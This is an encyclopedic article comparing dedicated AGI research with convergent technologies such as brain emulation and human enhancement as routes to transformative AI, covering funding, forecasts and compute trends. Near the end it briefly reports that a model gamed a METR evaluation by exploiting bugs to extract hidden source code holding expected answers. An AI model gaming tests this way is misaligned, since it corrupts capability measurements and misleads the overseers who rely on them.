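# Dedicated AGI research and convergent technologies as routes to transformative AI

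## The two routes and the terms used to compare them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it describe two broad routes. In the first, usually called dedicated AGI research, somebody tries to build it by concentrating money and staff on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can. The second, usually called convergent technologies, doesn't require anyone to aim at transformative AI. Neuroscience, biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing advance separately, mostly for medical and commercial reasons, and each makes the others easier. Eventually, somebody can copy a brain into software, borrow its algorithms, or raise people clever enough to build transformative AI themselves.

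### Transformative AI and AGI

"Transformative AI" began as a grantmaker's term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to explain what Open Philanthropy (a funder now called Coefficient Giving) meant to prioritise. He defined it as AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He acknowledged that this leaves a lot to judgment and added a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that drives the transition. It could do, for roughly what people would cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or that earned more than half of the world's wages. Or it could drive the transition itself, as sufficiently advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

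Both versions define the term by a system's effects and allow any design. A neural network trained on text could qualify, and so could a digital copy of a brain running in a data centre, so the term is useful for comparing routes that end in very different machines. Karnofsky also meant it to be looser than AGI. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technological progress enormously while lacking many human abilities.

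The looseness of this definition has caused confusion. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Some later writers also use the phrase more narrowly. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, an economics conference paper, opens with systems that match or exceed human cognition in virtually all domains, which is close to what other people mean by AGI.

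Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey of experts, defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human performance over a wide range of cognitive tasks. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, collects several rival readings of the word "general". On the popular one, an AGI can solve every problem that humans can solve, and people who hold this view tend to regard large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text by predicting what comes next) as the right path. A stricter reading requires an AGI to solve every computable problem. This reading has an exact mathematical form in AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. Wang's own project belongs to a more modest tradition, in which a general system can try any problem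 it can represent. Two forecasters who use different definitions can therefore give dates for AGI that are years apart without disagreeing about any fact.

### The 2002 report and two meanings of convergence

Much of the talk of convergence goes back to a 2002 US government report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce commissioned it, and Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited it. It grouped nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC), and described the state of these fields and what they might do together. Much of it concerns practical goals such as better health, help for people with disabilities, enhancement for soldiers, and easier interaction between industrial workers and their machines. One of the more ambitious passages predicts that understanding the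 mind and brain will lead to "a new species of intelligent machine systems", and that within half a century such machines might create enough wealth to feed, clothe, house and educate the whole world. This roughly fits the definition of transformative AI that Karnofsky gave fourteen years later.

(In research policy the word has since taken on a tamer sense. When the National Science Foundation put convergence research among its ten "Big Ideas" in 2016, it meant specialists from several disciplines working closely on one hard problem.)

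Somebody who expects transformative AI to come from convergence could be making either of two claims, and it matters which.

One claim is that faster chips, cheaper memory, better algorithms, more data and perhaps a few ideas from neuroscience will accumulate until AGI becomes affordable, and then somebody will build it. The result would be the same AGI that a dedicated project would have made, so the dispute is over how much a dedicated project adds. If these inputs determine how soon AGI arrives, extra money for an AGI team achieves very little in a decade when computers are far too slow. If the missing piece is a good design, the same money might achieve a great deal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects AGI to follow from general technological progress, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has long wanted a concentrated project, disagree over roughly this question.

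The other claim is that brain scanning, genetics and nanotechnology produce a different kind of intelligence, such as an emulated human mind or a biologically smarter human. Whether that happens before AGI depends on progress in microscopy and gene editing as much as on software. The order would matter a lot because an emulated person and a trained network would have different motives and pose different risks.

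The 2002 report makes both claims without separating them. Its passage on intelligent machines treats brain science as an input to engineering, while its title is about improving humans. Evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for the other. Chips have improved for a long time, which is a good reason to think that AGI is getting cheaper to build. It is a much weaker reason to think that anyone will soon scan a human brain and run it on a computer, because that also requires advances in microscopy and the biology of neurons, which may not come as quickly.

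### Four possible products

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, divides human-level AI into three kinds by how much each draws on the brain: AI built from the ground up, AI based loosely on the brain's principles, and the emulation of a particular human brain. Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed the same approaches in an essay for The Conversation and added enhanced humans as an indirect path.

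De novo AI is AI that engineers design or train without copying a brain, and today's large models are the main example. It depends on computer science, mathematics and the chip industry, and large models also need huge amounts of data. Bostrom imagined two versions. In one, programmers work top-down from mathematical principles and so have to understand what they are making. In the other, they partly substitute brute computation for insight, for instance by using genetic algorithms (programs that vary and select candidate solutions over many generations). Large models are closer to the second version because engineers specify the training process rather than what the model learns, so an AI can be de novo without anyone understanding it in detail.

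Brain-derived AI borrows some of the brain's algorithms or architecture without copying a person. Much of the literature calls it neuromorphic AI, though chip designers use the same word for hardware that imitates neurons. It needs everything that de novo AI needs, plus enough neuroscience to extract a principle and apply it without the biological details. The border with de novo AI is blurry, since artificial neural networks were first inspired by biology and Bostrom counted reinforcement learning (learning from reward) among the things already known about how brains work. It is sensible to call a system brain-derived only if new findings about brains shape its design, and by that standard today's language models count as de novo AI.

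Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a brain from a detailed scan, closely enough to behave as that brain would. It depends on neuroscience, microscopy, tissue chemistry, automated image analysis and very large computers. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation must match them by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would find the memory trace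 or report that there was none.

Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum that a model must reach before it counts as an emulation at all, good or bad. The model has to:

- cover approximately all the neurons, with "whole brain" meaning at least 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume;
- follow an accurate connectome, which is a map of the neurons and the connections between them;
- represent the different types of cell;
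- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit with no internal shape;
- run on the timescale at which neurons fire.

Partial brain emulation is a model, or the means of making one, that captures some of what makes brains intelligent but not a whole mind. Bostrom thought that work on emulation would probably lead to brain-derived AI before it produced even a distorted human-like mind. If he is right, people who fund emulation may get brain-derived AI first, even if they don't want it.

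Unlike the others, enhanced humans are not AI. Cognitive enhancement means raising human intelligence by genetic, medical or electronic means, so it depends on fields such as reproductive medicine and neurosurgery. It leads to transformative AI only through what the enhanced people go on to do. Bostrom argued that smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. This is an example of a technology coupling, in which progress towards one technology predictably speeds progress towards another. The spillover from emulation into brain-derived AI is another example.

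### How "dedicated" changed its meaning

In the 2000s, dedicated AGI research was the work of a few small groups on the edge of the field. *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013) records Goertzel's account of how they found one another. Goertzel was editing a book by researchers who aimed to build general intelligence, and he had to search to find enough of them. His working title, "Real AI", seemed likely to annoy people, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in passing. Meanwhile, Goertzel's colleague Bruce Klein tried to raise money from investors for AGI research, at first without success, and concluded that the subject needed a better reputation first.

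They responded with a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. About 40 researchers came, by Wang's count. Admission was free, and the two organisers, mainly Klein, covered the expenses out of limited personal funds. Goertzel said he realised there that many AI researchers had AGI projects but kept quiet about them for fear of looking foolish. An annual conference began in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

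AGI research attracted major funding in the next decade. Karnofsky listed the laboratories that had started since 2010, including DeepMind, which Google bought for $500 million, and OpenAI, whose backers had committed $1 billion. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) reported that most AI research was still narrow, but a significant amount aimed at AGI. The Millennium Project, a futures think tank, cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. The institute found that the largest project had over 100 times the full-time staff of the smallest. By 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had AGI as a stated goal.

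As budgets for AGI research grew, the range of methods narrowed. The early conferences were deliberately neutral between methods and included logic-based systems and models of human cognition as well as learning systems. Wang complains that the media and large companies have since led many people to equate "AGI" with "large language model". People who argued in the 2000s for or against funding "dedicated AGI research" were therefore discussing a different activity from the one the term now describes, with different researchers and a different technical approach.

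Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, reported that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. This is only a rough measure of the AGI effort, since it includes some spending on ordinary cloud computing and other business, and leaves out salaries and every other company. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software, though they admit that such numbers are hard to estimate precisely.

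At a generous $1 million per person per year, equipment included, the field's 500 people would cost $500 million, or about 0.07% of what the four companies planned to spend. Counting all 5,000 people at the same rate raises the share to roughly 0.7%. These estimates cover only the work that aims to copy a brain. Spending on convergent technologies as a whole is far larger, since medicine and the chip industry pay for much of the relevant science.

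Spending suggests that dedicated AGI research is the faster route, though a small field can still be held up by something that money does not quickly fix, and a large one can run into limits of its own. Which route is safer is a separate question that depends in good part on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. The four products start from very different places on alignment. The routes also differ in how much further funding would change. Another $1 billion would add about a seventh of one percent to the four companies' plans, but on the assumption above it would pay for all 500 emulation researchers for two years. Whether that is desirable depends on what else the research would speed up along the way. Differential technological development aims to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but with couplings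 like the one Bostrom described, a grant for protective technologies can end up advancing dangerous ones.

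## Arguments for and against concentrating effort on AGI

Years before large funders took an interest, Goertzel (2007) argued for a concentrated AGI effort in a talk that compared two approaches. The first was to learn how the brain works and reproduce its processes in software. He thought this would almost certainly succeed eventually, because brains do produce intelligence, but he guessed it would take until about 2040 because nobody understood higher cognition. The second was to take some inspiration from cognitive science and use computer science for the rest. He considered this riskier, because the designers might not be clever enough, but they wouldn't have to wait for neuroscientists to map the brain. He thought that with concerted funding it could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020.

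Goertzel also said that his system, Novamente, might reach AGI in five years if it received enough money and everything went right. At the time, Novamente was about 40% complete. It had been a spare-time project since 2001 and had only just gained three full-time staff, who were teaching a simulated humanoid to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists. Goertzel's company had sold parts of the software to customers such as the US National Institutes of Health, but they wanted fairly simple pattern-mining and language tools, and none would pay for a system that could reflect on itself. This is a serious argument for dedicated funding, because commercial work may not produce a general system if buyers only want narrow tools.

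Goertzel expects the benefits of AGI to far exceed the cost of developing it. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* quotes a 2020 interview in which he said that humanity could solve any other problem, including death and building nanotechnology, by first creating a benevolent AGI and then asking it for the solution. In the 2007 talk, he suggested that an AGI could also help scan and map the brain. On this view, it makes sense to fund AGI first and use it to develop the other technologies. The argument depends heavily on the AGI being benevolent, but includes no reason to expect that the first one will be.

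His forecasts have changed over time. He told the World Economic Forum (2018) that human-level AI was less than ten years away and needed no fundamentally new algorithms. In the 2020 interview he predicted five to twenty years, or five to seven for his own company with reasonable funding. Futurism's *Matter of Time* later quoted him as saying that three to eight years seemed quite plausible. The 2007 forecast was conditional on funding that his project never got, so he wasn't exactly wrong when 2020 passed without AGI, but the claim as he made it also remains untested.

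Other people got the money and spent it on large neural networks. In 2020 Goertzel expected that approach to stall fairly soon, and he thought the big companies were pursuing "intellectual dead ends". So a funder who accepted his general argument in 2007 and took his advice about what to build would have missed the method that has since made the most progress.

Goertzel helped collect some early evidence against his own position. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed people at the 2009 AGI conference and found them sceptical that massive funding would make much difference, especially if it went to only a few approaches. *AGI-09 Survey*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, adds that the participants' predicted dates moved by only a few years when they imagined $100 billion in funding. That figure is unreliable, because there were just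 21 participants and some of the forms said $1 billion by mistake. Still, the participants' scepticism carries some weight because they wanted AGI and might have received some of the money.

### Kurzweil's and Vinge's alternatives

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected AGI to come out of several technologies that mature together. He held that the price-performance of information technology doubles about every year, and that the rate of growth itself rises because more cost-effective technologies attract more investment. His example was the computer industry, which grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to over $1 trillion in annual revenue by 2005. In his account, funding is therefore mostly a consequence of the trend.

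In his account, computing supplies the hardware and brain scanning supplies the software. He claimed that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling each year and that researchers already had impressive models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. Nanotechnology would contribute faster molecular circuits and, eventually, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries. He gave dates:

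- supercomputers with enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and personal computers with as much by 2020;
- a detailed understanding of how every region of the brain works within two decades, so by about 2025;
- effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s;
- computers that pass the Turing test (conversing well enough for people to take them for human) by the end of the 2020s.

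Kurzweil's hardware forecast was quite good. He put the brain's capacity at about 10^16 calculations per second, an estimate that may be wrong, and Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011. His neuroscience forecast failed, as nobody has a detailed understanding of how all the brain's regions work, but conversational software still arrived roughly on schedule. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that judges took GPT-4.5, a language model prompted to adopt a human persona, for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil had a harder test in mind. The software came from training on text and owed almost nothing to brain scans. This supports the claim that cheaper inputs make AGI affordable, but not the claim that the convergent technologies would have to arrive together, because the software came even though neuroscience fell far behind.

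In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four ways technology might create greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become intelligent themselves, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He noted that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and he was more confident that one of the routes would work because there were several. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

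Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. Building on what people have should be easier than working out what they are and then reproducing all of it in a machine. He didn't want funding for AI research cut, though. He expected discoveries in each field to help the other, and he mainly wanted people to notice that research on networks and interfaces could matter as much as AI research.

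He also gave a reason to think extra effort on software might achieve little at first. Writing it would probably involve many false starts, so he expected the software to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. A dedicated team working before then would mostly be making those false starts, which is useful work but not what Goertzel was promising investors.

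### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had funded a large brain-research institute in Seattle, and what he saw of neuroscience made him doubt Kurzweil's dates. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published their objection in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of these would happen by 2045.

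Allen's main reason was what he and Greaves called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more", since each closer look reveals more variation. Neuroscience advances irregularly, through discoveries that nobody can schedule, whereas chips improve predictably because engineers know what to shrink next. Allen thought the brake applied to AI research as well.

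Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people model systems they don't understand, because an accurate enough copy will work whether or not the copyist knows why. Allen had partly anticipated this, arguing that even a perfect scan shows only where the parts are, and that the modeller still has to know how each part behaves before the model will run.

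Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the book. His main argument on the substance was that the human genome, which compresses to only about 50 million bytes, can't contain a separate design for each of the brain's trillions of connections. He argued that it must contain a much smaller set of rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly, and that researchers might learn those rules without cataloguing every variation.

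This is a good reply to part of Allen's case. It limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to use that design in an AI. But it helps little with copying a particular person, because it doesn't limit what an adult brain has learned. Even a short set of rules can also be very hard to work out from its results.

AI Impacts objected that Allen gave no measurements. Progress might be slow and much work might remain, but without numbers for both it is hard to rule out success by a given year. Fifteen years later, Allen looks right about the brain and probably wrong about AI. He assumed that people would have to understand intelligence to program it, but engineers have avoided that requirement by training large networks.

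### What experts expected from brain emulation

AI researchers disagreed sharply about whether copying a brain would help produce human-level AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. One question asked which research approaches might contribute the most to machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. Among people who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford, 46% chose whole brain emulation. None of the respondents from the 100 most-cited authors in AI chose it. Overall, 29% of respondents did.

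Seventy-two people from the AGI conferences replied, but only 29 of the most-cited authors did. Even if 10% of such authors favoured emulation, a sample of 29 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Leading AI researchers were therefore very probably less keen on emulation than the conference attendees, but the sample is too small to conclude that none of them favoured it. The conference group had its own bias. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other, and Bostrom had co-written a technical roadmap for brain emulation, so many attendees had probably heard the case for it at length.

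An earlier poll asked more directly which kind of machine would come first. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 forms at another Oxford conference. Of the 32 people who answered this question, 8 expected a machine extremely close to biology, 12 expected one substantially inspired by it, and 12 expected a completely artificial one. These numbers are not statistically different from an even split, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the whole poll "with a large grain of salt".

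Shortly before neural networks took over the field, Müller and Bostrom asked experts which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came top, ticked by 48% of respondents. About 40% ticked neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets, the three things that today's large models combine. The experts did not pick winners especially well, which favours funders spreading money across approaches for as long as nobody knows which one works.

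### Four directed programmes

Advocates of concentration cite famous projects that succeeded. Three large public programmes with hard scientific or technical goals, together with the present AGI laboratories, provide more mixed evidence.

| Programme | Aim | Money | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation Computer Systems (Japan) | Parallel computers that reason by logic and handle ordinary language | About $400 million | 1982–1992 | Working prototypes with almost no commercial use |
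| Human Genome Project (US-led, international) | The sequence of the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | 1990–2003 | About 92% of the genome, two years ahead of plan |
| Human Brain Project (EU) | Originally, a computer simulation of the whole human brain | About €607 million, including €406 million from the EU | 2013–2023 | Brain atlases, software and computing services, but no simulated brain |
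| AGI laboratories (mostly US) | AGI | Mostly private, with related data-centre spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year | 2010 to the present | General-purpose models in wide use, but no system that experts generally accept as AGI |

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, and the large electronics companies lent it researchers. They bet on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, and on special parallel machines to run it. The target was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, and on paper the project's largest machines roughly reached the lower end. But inferences per second turned out to be a poor measure of intelligence or usefulness. Meanwhile, ordinary chips improved so quickly that a general-purpose workstation became the better buy, which makes the project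 a strong example for Kurzweil of a broad trend overtaking a dedicated project.

The Human Genome Project began with a method that worked. Frederick Sanger had published his way of reading DNA in 1977, and automated machines were on sale before the project started. The job was to do the same thing billions of times, more cheaply. Everyone could count the letters finished and the cost of each. The researchers also practised on smaller genomes, finishing yeast in 1996 and a roundworm in 1998, so they found their mistakes before most of the human sequencing began. (The remaining 8% of the human genome consisted largely of repetitive stretches that the old methods couldn't handle, and other scientists completed it in 2022.)

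Even for the Human Genome Project, concentrated effort explains only part of the success. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome itself, and the public project sped up in response. Without the public project, somebody would still have sequenced the human genome, perhaps several years later. That speedup is valuable, but it is less than people usually claim when they cite the project.

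The Human Brain Project had neither a working method for simulating a human brain nor a good test of success. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a detailed model was possible within ten years. Nobody knew how much biological detail such a model needed, or how to tell whether a simulation with plausible electrical activity was doing what a brain does. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow scope and management and threatened a boycott. A mediation committee largely agreed with them, Markram lost control, and the project turned to building shared tools. Some of those tools are good, but the project did not produce a simulated human brain.

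When they started, AGI laboratories looked more like the Human Brain Project than the Human Genome Project, because they had a vague goal and no agreed method. In its early years, OpenAI worked on video games and a robot hand as well as on language. Several of the most important technologies came from elsewhere. Graphics chips came from the video-game industry, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from Google researchers working on machine translation in 2017.

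The case for concentrating effort on AGI changed around 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as computing power, data and model size increase. A laboratory could then train several small models, estimate how well a much larger one would perform, and show the estimate to investors. It also had a number to improve and could get results within months. Very large investments followed, as did rapid gains in measured ability.

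Concentrated funding seems to work well once there is a method to scale up, and rather badly before that. When Goertzel was asking for money in 2007, nobody had shown that any method would scale to general intelligence, and the experts at his own conference were probably right that $100 billion would have brought it only a few years closer. Small grants to many groups would have been a better use of the money.

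The AGI laboratories still share a weakness with the Fifth Generation project. They can measure prediction errors and test scores very precisely, but neither is the same as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that whole brain emulation has clearer milestones, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed, than AI, whose benchmarks are ambiguous. That is true of the earlier steps but not yet of the last one, as the Human Brain Project found, because a fast simulation of a well-scanned brain could still be wrong.

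### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body, put AGI at the top of its annual recommendations to Congress. It called for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggested long-term government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which would put those orders ahead of other customers'.

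The original Manhattan Project fits the pattern of the successful programmes in some ways. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and had a good idea of what a bomb required before the US Army took over the work in 1942. They were much less sure how to make the fuel, so the project funded plutonium reactors and several methods of enriching uranium at the same time. A government that copied the project faithfully would therefore back rival approaches, much as the experts in the AGI-09 survey advised.

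The funding comparison with the Manhattan Project is now out of date. The project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion in today's prices, which is about a twentieth of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. A government programme would be unlikely to relieve a shortage of funds, which was Goertzel's problem, but it might still get power stations built faster, improve security against spies and give the state more control.

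The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) objected in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing for AGI. If China wasn't, an American crash programme might prompt it to start.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, raises a different objection. It argues that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) assumes that rivals won't try to stop it. A state that expected to fall permanently under another's power would have strong reason to interfere first. It could easily spot a vast computing complex in the desert by satellite, and it could steal the model, sabotage the training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the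 data centre.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a stand-off in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it knows that the others can sabotage it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that governments rely on this deterrent, keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and compete in less provocative ways, such as making more chips at home.

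The deterrent depends on rivals seeing a dangerous project in time and roughly agreeing on what counts as one, which is much harder than counting missiles. A breakthrough in algorithms doesn't show up on satellite pictures, and a company can split a training run between several sites. A threat to attack data centres could also start the war it is meant to prevent. But the warning about provocation is persuasive even if the deterrent is unreliable, and it applies to companies as well as governments, because a rival state that fears American superintelligence has little reason to care whether the data centre belongs to the army or to a private company.

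In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, use them to train AI for research, and try to demonstrate a first version within 270 days, by August 2026. Its stated purpose is faster scientific discovery, and it leaves the pursuit of AGI to companies, which in 2026 still fund that work mostly with private money.

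## How AI laboratories turn money and computing into capability

Companies pay for AGI research themselves because they have a fairly dependable way of turning money into better models. They spend it on chips, electricity and staff. The chips supply training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and the staff look for algorithms that get more out of each operation. More compute and better algorithms usually produce a more capable model.

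### From dollars to effective compute

Training compute is the number of chips a laboratory uses, multiplied by the operations each chip can do per second, the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the training in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second. If 100,000 of them run at 40% of full speed for 100 days, they do about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train.

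Most of those operations go into two stages. In pretraining, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors in predicting text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Since late 2024 laboratories have also sold reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so using more compute when the model runs also improves the answers.

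Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. If a new method reaches a given score with a tenth of the operations that an older one needed, it is ten times as efficient. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) explains effective compute as the amount of computing that engineers in 2018 would have needed to match that year's models using the methods of 2012. By that measure, the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018.

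*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew about 2.8x a year. A public contest shows this kind of progress on a small scale, with volunteers competing to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware, so that only the method can change. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

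Effective compute is a simplification, because the same innovation can save different proportions of compute at different model sizes. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a tiny model but cuts it tenfold for an enormous one. It adds that researchers may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at creating new ones, and a single number can't separate these two kinds of progress.

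*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that innovations that help equally at every scale of computing account for only a minor share of the total gain from better algorithms. Much of the gain therefore goes only to developers who keep buying bigger computers. This makes it hard to separate the contribution of ideas from that of money, and it suggests that a small group with excellent researchers would get less out of the published methods than a rich laboratory does.

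### What concentrated spending added

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows 3,125-fold in five years. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grew 1.35x a year, a laboratory with a fixed budget would have to wait about 27 years (ln 3,125 ÷ ln 1.35) for the same increase. At Epoch AI's latest figure for AI chips, 1.49x a year since 2023, the wait would be about 20 years.

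This comparison overstates the effect of spending, because better chips account for part of the 5x growth in compute. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018 and found that each year chips became about 1.41x faster, laboratories used 1.69x as many of them, and training lasted 1.53x as long. Training costs have risen about 3.5x a year, so if compute rose 5x, each dollar bought about 1.43x as much compute as the year before.

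| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a frontier training run | 3.5x | about 525x |
| Compute per dollar | 1.43x | about 6x |
| Training compute (the two above multiplied) | 5x | 3,125x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8x | about 180x |
| Effective compute (the two above multiplied) | 14x | about 570,000x |

A laboratory that never raised its budget would have gained about 6x in physical compute over five years rather than 3,125x. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth. (The table is rough. The efficiency estimate is from 2024, and multiplying it by the compute trend ignores the dependence on size.)

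But laboratories could buy all this only because other industries had already built the inputs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in neural networks, on two Nvidia gaming cards. Gamers had paid for years of improvement in those chips, and phone makers had done the same for the factories in Taiwan that now produce most advanced AI chips. Hundreds of millions of people had filled the internet with text for reasons unrelated to training AI. None of these inputs was available in 1990, even to a government willing to spend billions on AGI.

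Kurzweil was therefore right that broad progress had to come first, after which concentrated money could speed things up enormously, as Goertzel argued. Broad progress and concentrated funding are harder to separate now, because AI companies have become the chip industry's most important customers. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of AI chips was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a generation of chips that Nvidia designed largely for AI. AI companies' spending on chips also benefits anyone else who needs huge computers, including people who hope to run brain emulations.

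### How capable the 2026 models are

Epoch AI also maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. A point has no natural meaning, but the technologist Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each rise of about five points has coincided with a doubling in the length of tasks that models can do. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would mean that models could do tasks about seven times longer each year.

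METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

By early 2026, the test was nearly too easy to measure what models could do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few difficult tasks to find where it would fail. Cheating also made models harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model exploited bugs, for example by extracting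 hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

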